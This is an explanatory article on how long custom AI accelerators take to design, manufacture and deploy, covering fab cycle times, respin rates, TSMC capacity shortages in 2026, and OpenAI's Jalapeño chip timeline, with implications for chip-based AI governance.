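# Lead times for custom AI chips and developers' reliance on off-the-shelf hardware

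## Custom chips, off-the-shelf chips and the argument from lead time

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs the arithmetic of neural networks much faster than a general-purpose processor. Developers train and run most advanced AI models on accelerators, often thousands at a time. Most developers buy or rent finished chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A few large companies also design their own chips, and Google's programme is the most mature. A new design usually takes one to two years or more to reach a data centre, while AI methods can change within months. This difference in pace influences which hardware developers choose, and it complicates any government attempt to slow or steer AI by restricting chip production.

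### What an accelerator does

Running a neural network means doing a long sequence of multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers, including the learned numbers called weights. In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, Dean (2019) of Google gave three reasons why this work suits a special chip. Networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic. Nearly everything they compute combines a few operations, chiefly matrix multiplication. They also do not need the circuitry that takes up much of an ordinary processor (CPU) and keeps unpredictable programs moving, for instance by guessing which instruction will come next. A designer can leave that circuitry out and use the space for multipliers.

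Less precise arithmetic needs fewer circuits. A circuit that multiplies two numbers, each with M stored bits of significant digits, needs a grid of (M + 1) × (M + 1) adders. The standard 32-bit format stores 23 such bits, so its multiplier needs 576 adders. Google's 16-bit format, bfloat16, stores 7 and needs 64 adders, so nine bfloat16 multipliers use as many adders as one 32-bit multiplier.

According to Dean, Google began designing its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), after estimating that running an improved speech recogniser on CPUs would require doubling the number of computers in its data centres. The first TPU had 65,536 small multipliers and ran on average 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of its day. It could run the neural networks that accounted for about 95 percent of Google's demand at the time.

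That first chip did only inference, running a trained model to get answers. Training comes earlier and sets the model's weights, with software adjusting them little by little to reduce the model's errors on examples. A single chip would need weeks or months for training jobs that developers want to finish in hours or days, so designers of training chips also have to design the network that connects many of them. Inference often has a different bottleneck. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and the chip has to fetch weights from memory again for each piece, so memory speed can matter more than the number of multipliers. For this reason, most data-centre accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor.

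In 2026, Google split its eighth TPU generation into two chips. According to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the TPU 8t has more computing power for training and the TPU 8i has more memory bandwidth for inference, though each can also do other work.

A TPU is an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip with circuits fixed for one class of job. GPUs were originally made for drawing images, but they also suit neural networks because they do many calculations in parallel. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) has circuits that engineers can rearrange after manufacture. *Democratizing Domain-Specific Computing* (2022) points out that loading a new design onto an FPGA takes seconds and doesn't require manufacturing a new chip. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts all three as AI chips when they are specialised for AI calculations.

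### Who designs, manufactures and buys the chips

Designing an accelerator and manufacturing it are separate businesses. Nvidia designs its GPUs and pays a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs, usually TSMC of Taiwan, to produce them. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70 percent. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also have chip programmes. Most such companies work with a design partner, and Broadcom and Marvell hold roughly 95 percent of that business.

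TSMC manufactures for all five of these companies as well, so a developer that designs its own chip still has to wait for manufacturing capacity. Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) lists what they and Nvidia compete for: advanced foundry capacity, HBM, the packaging that joins memory to processor, and the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Companies with custom chips also still buy Nvidia's. Meta, for example, has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips and has agreed to buy millions from Nvidia.

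Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It ranks Google first because of its TPUs. These estimates convert each chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU. The conversion is rough because it ignores differences in memory and software. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. That figure is based on chip sales and is a fair guide to the installed stock, the accelerators already made and in use at a given date.

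### Two senses of "custom"

Writers often confuse two meanings of "custom" chip. The first is an accelerator that an organisation designs, or has a partner design, mainly for its own use. An off-the-shelf chip, by contrast, is a finished accelerator that any permitted customer can buy or rent. The second is a specialised chip, which runs a narrower range of computations efficiently, whoever owns the design. The term ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) literally describes a specialised chip, but the trade press mostly uses it for chips that big companies design for themselves.

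An Nvidia GPU is a simple case of an off-the-shelf chip, because anyone legally allowed to buy one can, and it is among the least specialised accelerators. It still suits some algorithms better than others. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) observes that today's leading algorithms are in effect co-designed with GPUs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, consist largely of the parallel matrix arithmetic that engineers build GPUs to do.

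A TPU that Google uses for its own models is custom in the first sense and moderately specialised. Google's engineers sized the fast on-chip memory in the TPU 8i to fit the working data of large reasoning models, and they set the bandwidth of the network between chips to suit training runs for models with trillions of parameters. Programmers can still write quite different models for a TPU, provided that the models consist mostly of linear algebra.

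Now suppose that Google rents the same TPU to another developer, such as Anthropic, which announced plans in October 2025 to use up to one million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. The chip is just as specialised as before, but for Anthropic it is an off-the-shelf product, which the company can use without designing anything. "Custom" in the first sense therefore describes a relation between a chip and a user, and the same chip can be custom for Google and off-the-shelf for Anthropic at once. The relation can also change over time. Gardizy recounts in *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs Amid Google’s Push* that TPUs were largely confined to Google's own cloud for years. By October 2026, Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, Google was also selling TPU systems for customers' own data centres and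 had more than 100 significant TPU customers.

The last case is the HC1, a chip from the start-up Taalas with the weights of one model fixed in its circuits. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip writes about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best. Users can change how much text the model takes in at once and add small adjustments to its behaviour, but the chip runs no other model, as heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* stresses. Although the HC1 is about as specialised as a chip can be, it is not custom in the first sense, because Meta did not order it and Taalas offered it to outside developers as a service. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has since agreed to buy Taalas and plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs (AMD,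 2026).

Google's TPU is custom but not very narrow, while the HC1 is extremely narrow but not custom. A rule against "custom chips" would therefore cover different hardware depending on which sense of "custom" was intended.

### Lead time

The lead time of a chip is the time from the start of work on it to its use in data centres. Engineers design the chip and send the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out. When the manufactured chips come back, the engineers test them and get software to run on them, which is called bring-up. If they find serious faults, they may need a respin, a corrected version that the foundry has to manufacture again. The process has a high one-off development cost, which comes before anyone sells or uses a single chip. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a paper on automating chip design, puts the cost of the process at more than $400 million for a new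 chip.

A lead time is hard to interpret without its start and end points. Dean's figure of 18 to 24 months runs from the start of the design project to installation in a working data centre. In *Democratizing Domain-Specific Computing*, the figure is usually more than 18 months, from the initial design to the return of the first chips from the foundry. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports nine months for OpenAI's first chip, but that period ends even earlier, at tape-out. Taalas claims it can put a new model into hardware two months after receiving it, but that figure excludes the time spent developing the underlying platform.

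Release cadence, the interval between successive generations of a chip, differs from lead time. Meta says it can release a new accelerator every six months or less by reusing parts of its designs. Each chip may still have taken much longer than that to develop, because several generations can be in development at once.

### The four premises

The argument from lead time concerns the position of a developer with a new algorithm and no chip made for it. It has four numbered premises:

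1. A chip designed for a new algorithm arrives one to two years or more after work on it starts.
2. Algorithms often change within that time.
3. Existing chips run most new algorithms well enough meanwhile, so developers start on off-the-shelf hardware.
4. A restriction on custom chips therefore has little effect at first. It has a later effect only if the algorithm lasts and a chip of its own would have run it much better.

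Chip designers worry about the first two premises too. Dean adds that an accelerator must typically stay in service for at least three years to pay for itself, so its architects have to predict where machine learning will be two to five years ahead. The second premise supports the argument only if the changes make a dedicated design a poor fit, and a developer can change the training data or the size of a model without changing the arithmetic. People in the industry also draw different lessons from these premises. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering expects a brand new algorithm to appear within 18 months of a narrow design, but still sees an advantage in the design because its owner stays ahead until competitors have customised chips too.

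The third premise depends on what "well enough" means. Inventing and testing an algorithm may not require much hardware. Barnett (2025) notes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that the researchers who introduced the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia GPUs. Serving hundreds of millions of users requires far more, and Google found its existing computers inadequate for speech recognition at that stage.

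The first sentence of the fourth premise is a conclusion that follows from the other three premises, if they hold. The second sentence adds two conditions, and both must be met before a developer loses anything by doing without the chip. The premise also covers only restrictions on custom chips. "Existing chips" in the third premise includes rented TPUs as well as GPUs, so the distinction that matters to a developer is between chips that already exist and chips that have yet to be designed. If a government stopped the manufacture of all new accelerators, it would also cut off the off-the-shelf supply, and the argument would not apply in this form.

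### Why governments care

Governments that want to influence AI tend to focus on hardware because it is easier to control than the alternatives. Software and algorithms are easy to copy, and CSET judges general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms to be poor targets for controls. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that large numbers of chips are detectable, that advanced training needs many of them, that officials can count them, and that few companies supply them. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which states would track new chips and monitor their use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the American rules identify a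 chip by its performance, its performance density or its marketing for data centres. These criteria do not include whether a chip is custom, in either sense of the word.

Timing matters to such policies because better algorithms steadily weaken them. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a restriction on custom chips takes two years to have any effect, then even at the slowest of those rates, developers would by then need only about a ninth as much computing power to do the same work.

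## The stages from specification to working servers

The lead time in the argument's first premise covers the work before and after tape-out. Engineers can overlap many tasks before tape-out because they are still working on files, but most steps after it have to happen in order because they produce a physical object. *Design Conductor 2.0* puts the work up to tape-out at 18 to 36 months for a team of hundreds, which usually starts from an existing design. TSMC then takes around four to six months to make and package the chips, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* (2026). A new design normally goes through the factory at least twice, once for test chips and once for volume production, so manufacturing alone can take 8 to 12 months.

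Chip companies rarely publish how long each stage takes, and several of the times in this table are rough estimates.

| Stage | What it waits for | Approximate time | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload forecast and architecture | A decision about which models the chip will run | Part of the 18 to 36 months before tape-out | Early work on software |
| Circuit description (RTL) | The architecture | Part of the same period | Verification of finished blocks |
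| Verification | Blocks to test | About half of project time | Circuit description, layout, software |
| Physical layout | Circuit descriptions that have stopped changing | Part of the same period | Verification, package design |
| Tape-out and masks | The final layout | A few weeks | The first wafer layers |
| Wafer processing | Masks and factory capacity | Three to four months | Software, server design |
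| Packaging with HBM | Working dies and memory stacks | One to two months | Software, server design |
| Bring-up | The first packaged chips | Weeks to months | Early qualification tests |
| Respin, if needed | A diagnosis of the fault | Five to eight months | Software work on the faulty chips |
| Qualification | Chips of the version meant for production | Six weeks or more | Server testing |
| Server integration | Chips, boards, cooling and power | Weeks to months | Qualification |
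| Volume production | An accepted version and booked capacity | Four to six months to the first output | Installation of early servers |

### Design work before tape-out

A project begins with a forecast of the models that the chip will run. Architects use it to decide how many multipliers, how much on-chip memory and how much HBM bandwidth to provide. They test these choices on software models of the chip and then write a specification for the other engineers. No manufacturing step holds up this stage, but changing the specification later is risky. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, attributes 70 percent of respins to design errors that followed changes in the specification. A developer whose algorithm changes halfway through a project must therefore either freeze the specification and accept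 a chip that is partly out of date, or change it and accept a higher chance of faults.

Engineers next describe the circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which sets out what each block of the chip does at every tick of its clock. Several teams can write different blocks at the same time.

Verification means checking, before manufacture, that the described circuit meets the specification. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives the example of a buffer that passes data between two blocks. An engineer adds a stage to the buffer to remove a delay in the circuit. The new buffer works as long as the receiving block is ready for data, so a short test may reveal nothing wrong. But if the receiving block suddenly stops accepting data, the buffer can take in an item it has no room for and lose it. Engineers have to look for such cases in every block and then in combinations of blocks.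 Even a small block needs a lot of testing. The AI system in *Design Conductor 2.0* generated 918,000 test cases for a single unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers.

Simulating a whole accelerator in software is far slower than running the real chip, so companies also use emulators, which are special hardware that imitates the design. Siemens (2026) announced that it and Nvidia had captured trillions of clock cycles in days on a Siemens emulation system. A finished chip with a 1-gigahertz clock runs a trillion cycles in about 17 minutes and about 86 trillion in its first day of use, so a fault that depends on a rare coincidence can escape all the earlier tests. Emulators also let programmers start work before any chip exists, which is one of the most useful overlaps in the process.

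Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, based on an industry survey. In a project of 18 to 36 months, that would be about 9 to 18 months, though much of verification runs alongside the circuit description and the layout.

In physical layout, software converts the circuit description into logic gates, and engineers use other software to place the gates and route the wires between them. Signals have to arrive within one clock tick, which is a billionth of a second at 1 gigahertz, and the chip must not draw too much power or overheat. Engineers can lay out finished blocks while colleagues are still changing others, but they can't complete the final layout until every block is finished, because small edits can have large physical effects. Wang points out that changing one line of the description can disturb the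 placement and timing of a wide area if the line controls a signal that feeds many parts of the chip.

This work accounts for most of the one-off development cost. The figure of more than $400 million in *Design Conductor 2.0* comes from Verkor, which builds an AI system for designing chips and so has some interest in a high estimate of the usual cost. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* reports that several start-ups made chips of an older, 7-nanometre generation for $50 million to $75 million each, including software, design and tape-out. The estimates need not conflict, because a start-up's first chip can be much simpler than a leading accelerator and design costs have risen with each manufacturing generation.

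### Masks and wafer processing

After tape-out, a mask shop turns the finished layout into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one exposure of the wafer. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, published in Semiconductor Engineering before 7-nanometre production began, cites a survey in which mask makers expected each mask for 7-nanometre chips to take about 9.5 days. Drawing the pattern is the slowest part. The article describes a new machine with 262,144 electron beams that cut this step from 30 hours to 10. At 10 hours per mask, a set of 81 masks would still occupy one machine for about 34 days, so mask shops use several machines at once. The foundry can start on the lowest layers while the mask shop finishes the masks for the upper ones.

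Masks are expensive. *Design Conductor 2.0* estimates a set for a 2-nanometre chip at more than $30 million. Test wafers cost little by comparison: SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*, from 2021, put the price of a 3-nanometre wafer at above $20,000, which makes a batch of 25 about half a million dollars. (Names such as "3-nanometre" identify manufacturing generations and no longer measure any particular part of a chip.)

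A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many copies of the chip. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the mask's pattern onto it, and then remove, add or alter material where the pattern allows. TSMC's 3-nanometre process has well over 1,000 steps, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*. Each layer sits on top of the last, so a factory cannot work on two layers of the same wafer at once. With more machines it can make more wafers, but each wafer still has to go through every step in order.

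Factory managers estimate the total with a simple product:

time in the factory ≈ number of mask layers × days per layer

Robert Leachman, an engineering professor at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that an average factory took 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best took 0.8. The number of layers in a 3-nanometre chip is less certain, but 80 to 100 seems a fair assumption. TSMC's 5-nanometre process uses 81 masks, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. The original 3-nanometre process uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) for up to 25 layers, compared with 14 in the 5-nanometre process. AnandTech's *TSMC's 3nm Journey* reports that a later version, N3E, uses six fewer EUV layers. One EUV exposure can replace several exposures by older methods, so the total number of layers does not rise in proportion to the number that use EUV.

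Ninety layers take 72 days at the best rate of 0.8 days per layer, 90 days at 1 day per layer, and 135 days at 1.5 days per layer. Changing the count to 80 or 100 layers moves the middle figure by only ten days, so the factory's pace matters more than the exact number of layers.

Other evidence points to the upper half of that range. SemiAnalysis put the time for TSMC's 5-nanometre process at about three months, or 1.1 days for each of its 81 masks, and reported a much longer time for 3-nanometre chips. At 1.1 days each, 90 layers would take about 100 days. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for the next generation. Three to four months is therefore a reasonable estimate for a 3-nanometre wafer.

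Exposing the wafers takes very little of that time. Wafers travel in batches of about 25, and Leachman estimated that a batch could spend 45 minutes at the exposure machine, so ninety visits would take less than three days. The other steps take longer, but according to the engineering website EmbeddedRelated, wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting for machines.

Wafers wait because factory owners keep their costly machines busy. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait is the processing time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the machine is busy. The average wait is therefore 4 times the processing time when the machine is busy 80 percent of the time, and 19 times when it is busy 95 percent of the time. Real factories schedule their work and do better than this model, but their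 waits also grow steeply as machines near full use. A factory can run wafers through at close to the bare processing time only when it has few orders.

Under a second formula, Little's law, the number of wafers in progress equals the rate of output multiplied by the time each wafer takes. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC was heading for 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres. At that rate, if each wafer takes 100 days, about 600,000 would be in progress at any moment.

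A customer can ask for a "hot lot", a batch that goes ahead of the others at each machine. Culpium reports that TSMC charges a large premium for these and does not guarantee them. This works only for a few batches, since each one lengthens the wait for the rest. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, promises to finish ordinary 2-nanometre orders in 50 days and urgent ones in 15 by processing wafers one at a time. But it does not plan mass production until 2027.

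### From wafer to working server

After processing, the manufacturer tests the wafer and cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. In a data-centre accelerator, one or more dies sit beside stacks of HBM on a shared base that carries the fine wiring between them. TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS. Packaging cannot start until both the dies and the memory have arrived. Engineers design the package and study its heat flow before tape-out, and memory companies make the HBM while the wafers are being processed. Culpium's four to six months covers both wafer processing and packaging. Subtracting three to four months for the wafers leaves one to two months for packaging and final tests.

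Bring-up starts when the first packaged chips arrive. Engineers check that the chip powers on, that its clock and memory work, and that it gives correct answers, and then they run real models. They may find faults that no single team could have found earlier. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes designs in which each block is correct and the software starts normally on an emulator, yet the product fails because separate teams made different assumptions about power, firmware (the chip's built-in software) or workloads. How long bring-up lasts depends mainly on what the engineers find and how much software they wrote in advance.

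Qualification checks whether the chip will keep working for years. In a common test, engineers run sample chips hot and at raised voltage for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and look for failures. In other tests, they repeatedly heat and cool the package. Some of this testing can start during bring-up, but engineers may have to repeat part of it after a respin.

Server integration means putting the accelerators on boards, connecting them to processors, networks and cooling, and testing whole racks. Engineers can design the boards and racks while the foundry makes the first wafers, but they need real chips to test them fully. A rack cannot go into service until all its components have arrived and the data centre has enough power and cooling for it.

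For volume production, the factory makes another run of wafers, this time in large numbers. A cautious company waits for the results of bring-up and qualification before ordering them. Starting earlier can save months, but the company may have to scrap the wafers if the tests reveal a serious fault.

### Late projects and respins

The best-known figures on faults and delays come from a survey that Wilson Research Group carries out for Siemens EDA, which sells verification software. In the 2024 edition, which had 597 participants, 14 percent of projects achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, according to Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*. Seventy-five percent of projects were behind schedule, according to Semiconductor Engineering's article on the survey. In earlier years, about 30 percent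 had succeeded the first time and about two-thirds had run late. The 75 percent includes both short and long delays, so it does not show how many months projects lost.

Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* found that only 5 percent of respondents working on chips other than FPGAs reported first-silicon success, down from 14 percent. There were 320 such respondents, so the 5 percent represents about 16 people. Chance alone would normally move the figure by only two or three percentage points, much less than this drop.

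The choice of respondents is a bigger source of doubt. Siemens excluded its account team's customers from the 2024 sample to reduce bias, but it also changed how it found participants. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing exact figures from 2024 onwards with those from 2007 to 2022. Siemens' 2024 report describes a random sample from industry lists, while its later paper describes recruitment through a sample provider. The drop from 24 percent in 2022 to 14 percent in 2024 may partly reflect a different group of people. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is more reliable, although many people skipped certain questions in 2024.

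The 2026 sample also had an especially large share of people working on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators. That may explain some of the fall, but it makes the result more relevant to custom AI chips. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the earlier decline was especially marked among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies.

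A respin repeats much of the process. Engineers find the fault, correct the design and check it again. The mask shop then makes new masks, and the foundry processes and packages new wafers. If the correction and masks take one to two months and manufacturing takes another four to six, one respin adds five to eight months. At the 2024 rate, 86 percent of projects need at least one respin, so the average delay across all projects would be about four to seven months. At the 2026 rate of 95 percent, it would be about five to eight months. Projects that need two or more respins push the average higher.

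Some faults can be fixed by changing only the wiring in the upper layers. This can reduce the delay if the foundry has kept a few unfinished wafers with the transistors already in place, because it can add the new wiring without repeating the lower layers. Schirrmeister says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Planned respins lengthen the lead time but don't make the project late.

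A faulty first version can sometimes still ship, because programmers may be able to work around the fault, for example by leaving one feature of the chip unused and accepting some loss of speed. A company that makes chips for its own data centres can do this more freely than one that sells them, because it also controls the software. The survey counts versions before production, so it probably already treats a first version that went into production with tolerable faults as a success. But a developer can also put faulty chips to limited use while it waits for a respin. If a third of the projects needing a respin could do this well enough to lose no time, the average delay at the 2026 rate would fall to about three to five months.

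### The queue for capacity in 2026

A working design still needs manufacturing capacity, which is scarce in 2026. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand had outstripped what the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3- and 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS packaging were all still in short supply.

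The 3-nanometre process became crowded because the main accelerator families moved to it at about the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI products will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, with most of the rest going to phones and ordinary processors. Its authors expected TSMC to run these lines at more than 100 percent of their planned capacity in the second half of 2026. Since TSMC cannot add enough capacity quickly, extra wafers for one customer mostly have to come from another. By their calculation, moving 5 percent of the phone makers' 3-nanometre wafers to AI would yield about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, if the memory and packaging were available.

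Memory is often the next obstacle. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank, notes that only three large companies make HBM and that it takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Customers have reserved much of the output under long contracts, so a new buyer may be unable to get more at any price. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three manufacturers, said the shortage could last until 2030. Packaging was a milder problem in the spring, when Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing. Even so, CNAS reports that a shortage of CoWoS packaging capacity led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

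TSMC's method of allocating capacity favours customers who can plan far ahead. According to Culpium, each customer tells TSMC how many wafers it will want in each quarter, TSMC decides how many to allocate, and the customer pays around six months before manufacturing starts. Manufacturing takes another four to six months, so the customer pays up to a year before it receives any chips. In early 2026, larger customers were already reserving capacity two to three years ahead.

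A newcomer is poorly placed to make that commitment. The first version of its chip will probably need changes, so if it books production before bring-up, a respin of five to eight months could make it miss the slot. If it waits for a working chip, it joins the queue late. TSMC also has reason to doubt a newcomer's forecasts. It worries about building factories for demand that then disappears, and CNAS reports that it reserves capacity for customers with long records of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices. A large customer can also move its allocation between products, which a company with only one chip can't do. In March 2026, for example, Nvidia switched capacity from the H200, a GPU whose sales to China had stalled, to Rubin.

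Even large customers with good records cannot always get all the capacity they want. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for extra capacity from both Nvidia and Broadcom, and Google could not secure enough to meet its 2026 targets. These companies already had very large allocations and were seeking more. Chen reports that Nvidia and Apple continued to dominate TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna, obtained more 3-nanometre wafers as Amazon sent more AI chips to tape-out. A custom-chip programme can therefore increase its supply during a shortage, at least if it has the backing of a very large company.

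The queue affects a newcomer's test chips much less than its volume production. Test chips need only a few batches of 25 wafers, a tiny fraction of 180,000 wafers a month, and a design partner such as Broadcom may be able to place the order under its existing relationship with TSMC. A new developer could therefore have a working chip in the laboratory on schedule and still wait a year or more for enough chips to fill a data centre.

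TSMC is adding capacity, but a new factory takes two to four years to build. The company said at its October 2026 earnings call that its second Arizona factory would start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and that an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, would follow in the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). CNAS describes 2-nanometre capacity as booked through 2028.

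The shortage also affects developers who rely on off-the-shelf chips. In spring 2026, renting an H100, a GPU from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier. Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist GPU cloud company they knew for a small cluster, but other customers had already taken everything. A developer can start on existing chips without waiting for a new design, as assumed in the third premise, but in 2026 it may have to wait for the chips themselves.

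## Recorded lead times and what they count

The stages in the previous section add up to more than two years, even without testing or a respin, yet companies publish lead times as short as nine months. Much of the gap arises because each company chooses which events mark the start and end of its lead time.

### Where the clock starts and stops

A lead time can be counted from the hiring of the project's first engineers, the start of architecture work, or the start of circuit design. Counting from the first hires, the earliest of these, includes the time a company new to chip design spends building a team, which a company with experienced chip designers mostly avoids.

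The fourth applies to a company that adapts an earlier chip. It can start counting when the adaptation begins and leave out the work it inherits. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) describes such a series. Meta developed its MTIA 400 accelerator from the MTIA 300, and the next two models use the same chassis, racks and network as the 400. A chip that is new to its owner may also inherit earlier work. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* points out that Broadcom speeds up its work by reusing its own logic in different customers' chips.

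There are also four plausible ends:

- **Tape-out:** the design is finished, but no chip exists yet.
- **First working silicon:** a manufactured chip runs real models in a laboratory.
- **First deployment:** some chips do useful work in a data centre.
- **Volume deployment:** there are enough chips to carry a substantial part of the developer's work. This end has no agreed threshold, so a date for it means little without a quantity.

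The word "production" is also ambiguous. Chipmakers usually mean manufacture in quantity, whereas people who run data centres call a chip "in production" once it handles live work. These two events can be months apart. Meta uses the word in the second sense for the MTIA 300.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first accelerator, is the best recent case to work through because OpenAI, its partner Broadcom and outside analysts have all given dates for it. It is an inference chip, and Tom's Hardware estimates that its main die is almost as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. OpenAI designed the chip, Broadcom turned the design into something TSMC could manufacture, and the electronics company Celestica helped with the boards and racks.

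OpenAI had a small chip team by mid-2023, according to Tom's Hardware. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the first hiring for this project to mid-2024. *OpenAI is creating its own in-house chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (Seipel, 2024) covered the partnership in October 2024. The team then had about 20 engineers and was aiming for a 2026 release, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI reportedly builds custom AI chips as it embraces AMD*.

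OpenAI showed its own timeline in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an industry conference. According to ServeTheHome's (2026) report from the session, the timeline dated the architecture concept to late 2024, the final circuit description to 2025 and tape-out to late 2025. Shan and colleagues date tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after the first hiring.

OpenAI (2026) gives a much shorter figure in its announcement of June 24, 2026, of nine months from initial design to tape-out. Counting back from November 2025 puts the start in about February 2025, some months after the architecture concept. "Initial design" therefore probably means the start of detailed circuit design, though OpenAI does not define the term.

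The start of the nine-month period is hard to reconcile with an early 2025 Reuters report, relayed by Futurum Group (2025), that an OpenAI team of 40 was already finalising the design and planned to send it to TSMC in the coming months. OpenAI may have missed that target, or reworked the design so heavily that it started counting again. Either way, its engineers had probably done substantial work on a chip before the nine months began.

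OpenAI's summary at the top of the same announcement describes the nine months as "from design to production". That is wrong in either sense of "production". At tape-out, TSMC had not yet made the chips, and in June 2026 OpenAI had only engineering samples running in a laboratory. Two months later, *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still carrying out production qualification.

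Shan and colleagues also describe their test results as coming "nine months" into the programme, but they are counting from tape-out in November 2025 to their tests in August 2026. This period follows the nine months from initial design to tape-out, so OpenAI took about 18 months to go from initial design to a tested chip.

The date of the first working silicon is less certain. Shan and colleagues report three months of bring-up by late August, which implies that chips arrived around late May 2026. OpenAI's timeline has its Codex coding model running on the chip early in the year. TSMC usually takes four to six months, so chips from a November tape-out would arrive between March and May. OpenAI's date fits the early end of that range, and Shan and colleagues' date fits the late end. Shan and colleagues also say that the November tape-out covered the whole package, including the memory connections.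 If OpenAI sent the main die to the factory earlier, it could have had test chips sooner.

First deployment was still only planned in the autumn. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that Broadcom expected the chip to be in commercial use at Microsoft and other partners by the end of 2026. By August, OpenAI was promising a limited number of systems in 2026 and greater capacity in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño in the quarter that ended on August 2. In the transcript in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), he used "production shipments" for a new Google TPU but only "shipped" for Jalapeño. He may have meant engineering samples, which were all that OpenAI had in late August, according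 to Shan and colleagues.

OpenAI had not publicly confirmed a first deployment by early December 2026. Around then, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported that the company was still negotiating over a data centre for about 300 megawatts of the chips. Those talks do not rule out a small deployment elsewhere before the end of the year.

The table gives the time in months between each pair of events. It assumes July 2024 for "the middle of 2024", November 2024 for "late 2024", May 2026 for working silicon, and December for events planned for the end of a year.

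| Clock starts | Tape-out (November 2025) | First working silicon (May 2026) | First deployment (planned, December 2026) | Volume deployment (forecast, December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hiring (July 2024) | 16 | 22 | 29 | 41 |
| Architecture (November 2024) | 12 | 18 | 25 | 37 |
| "Initial design" (February 2025) | 9 | 15 | 22 | 34 |

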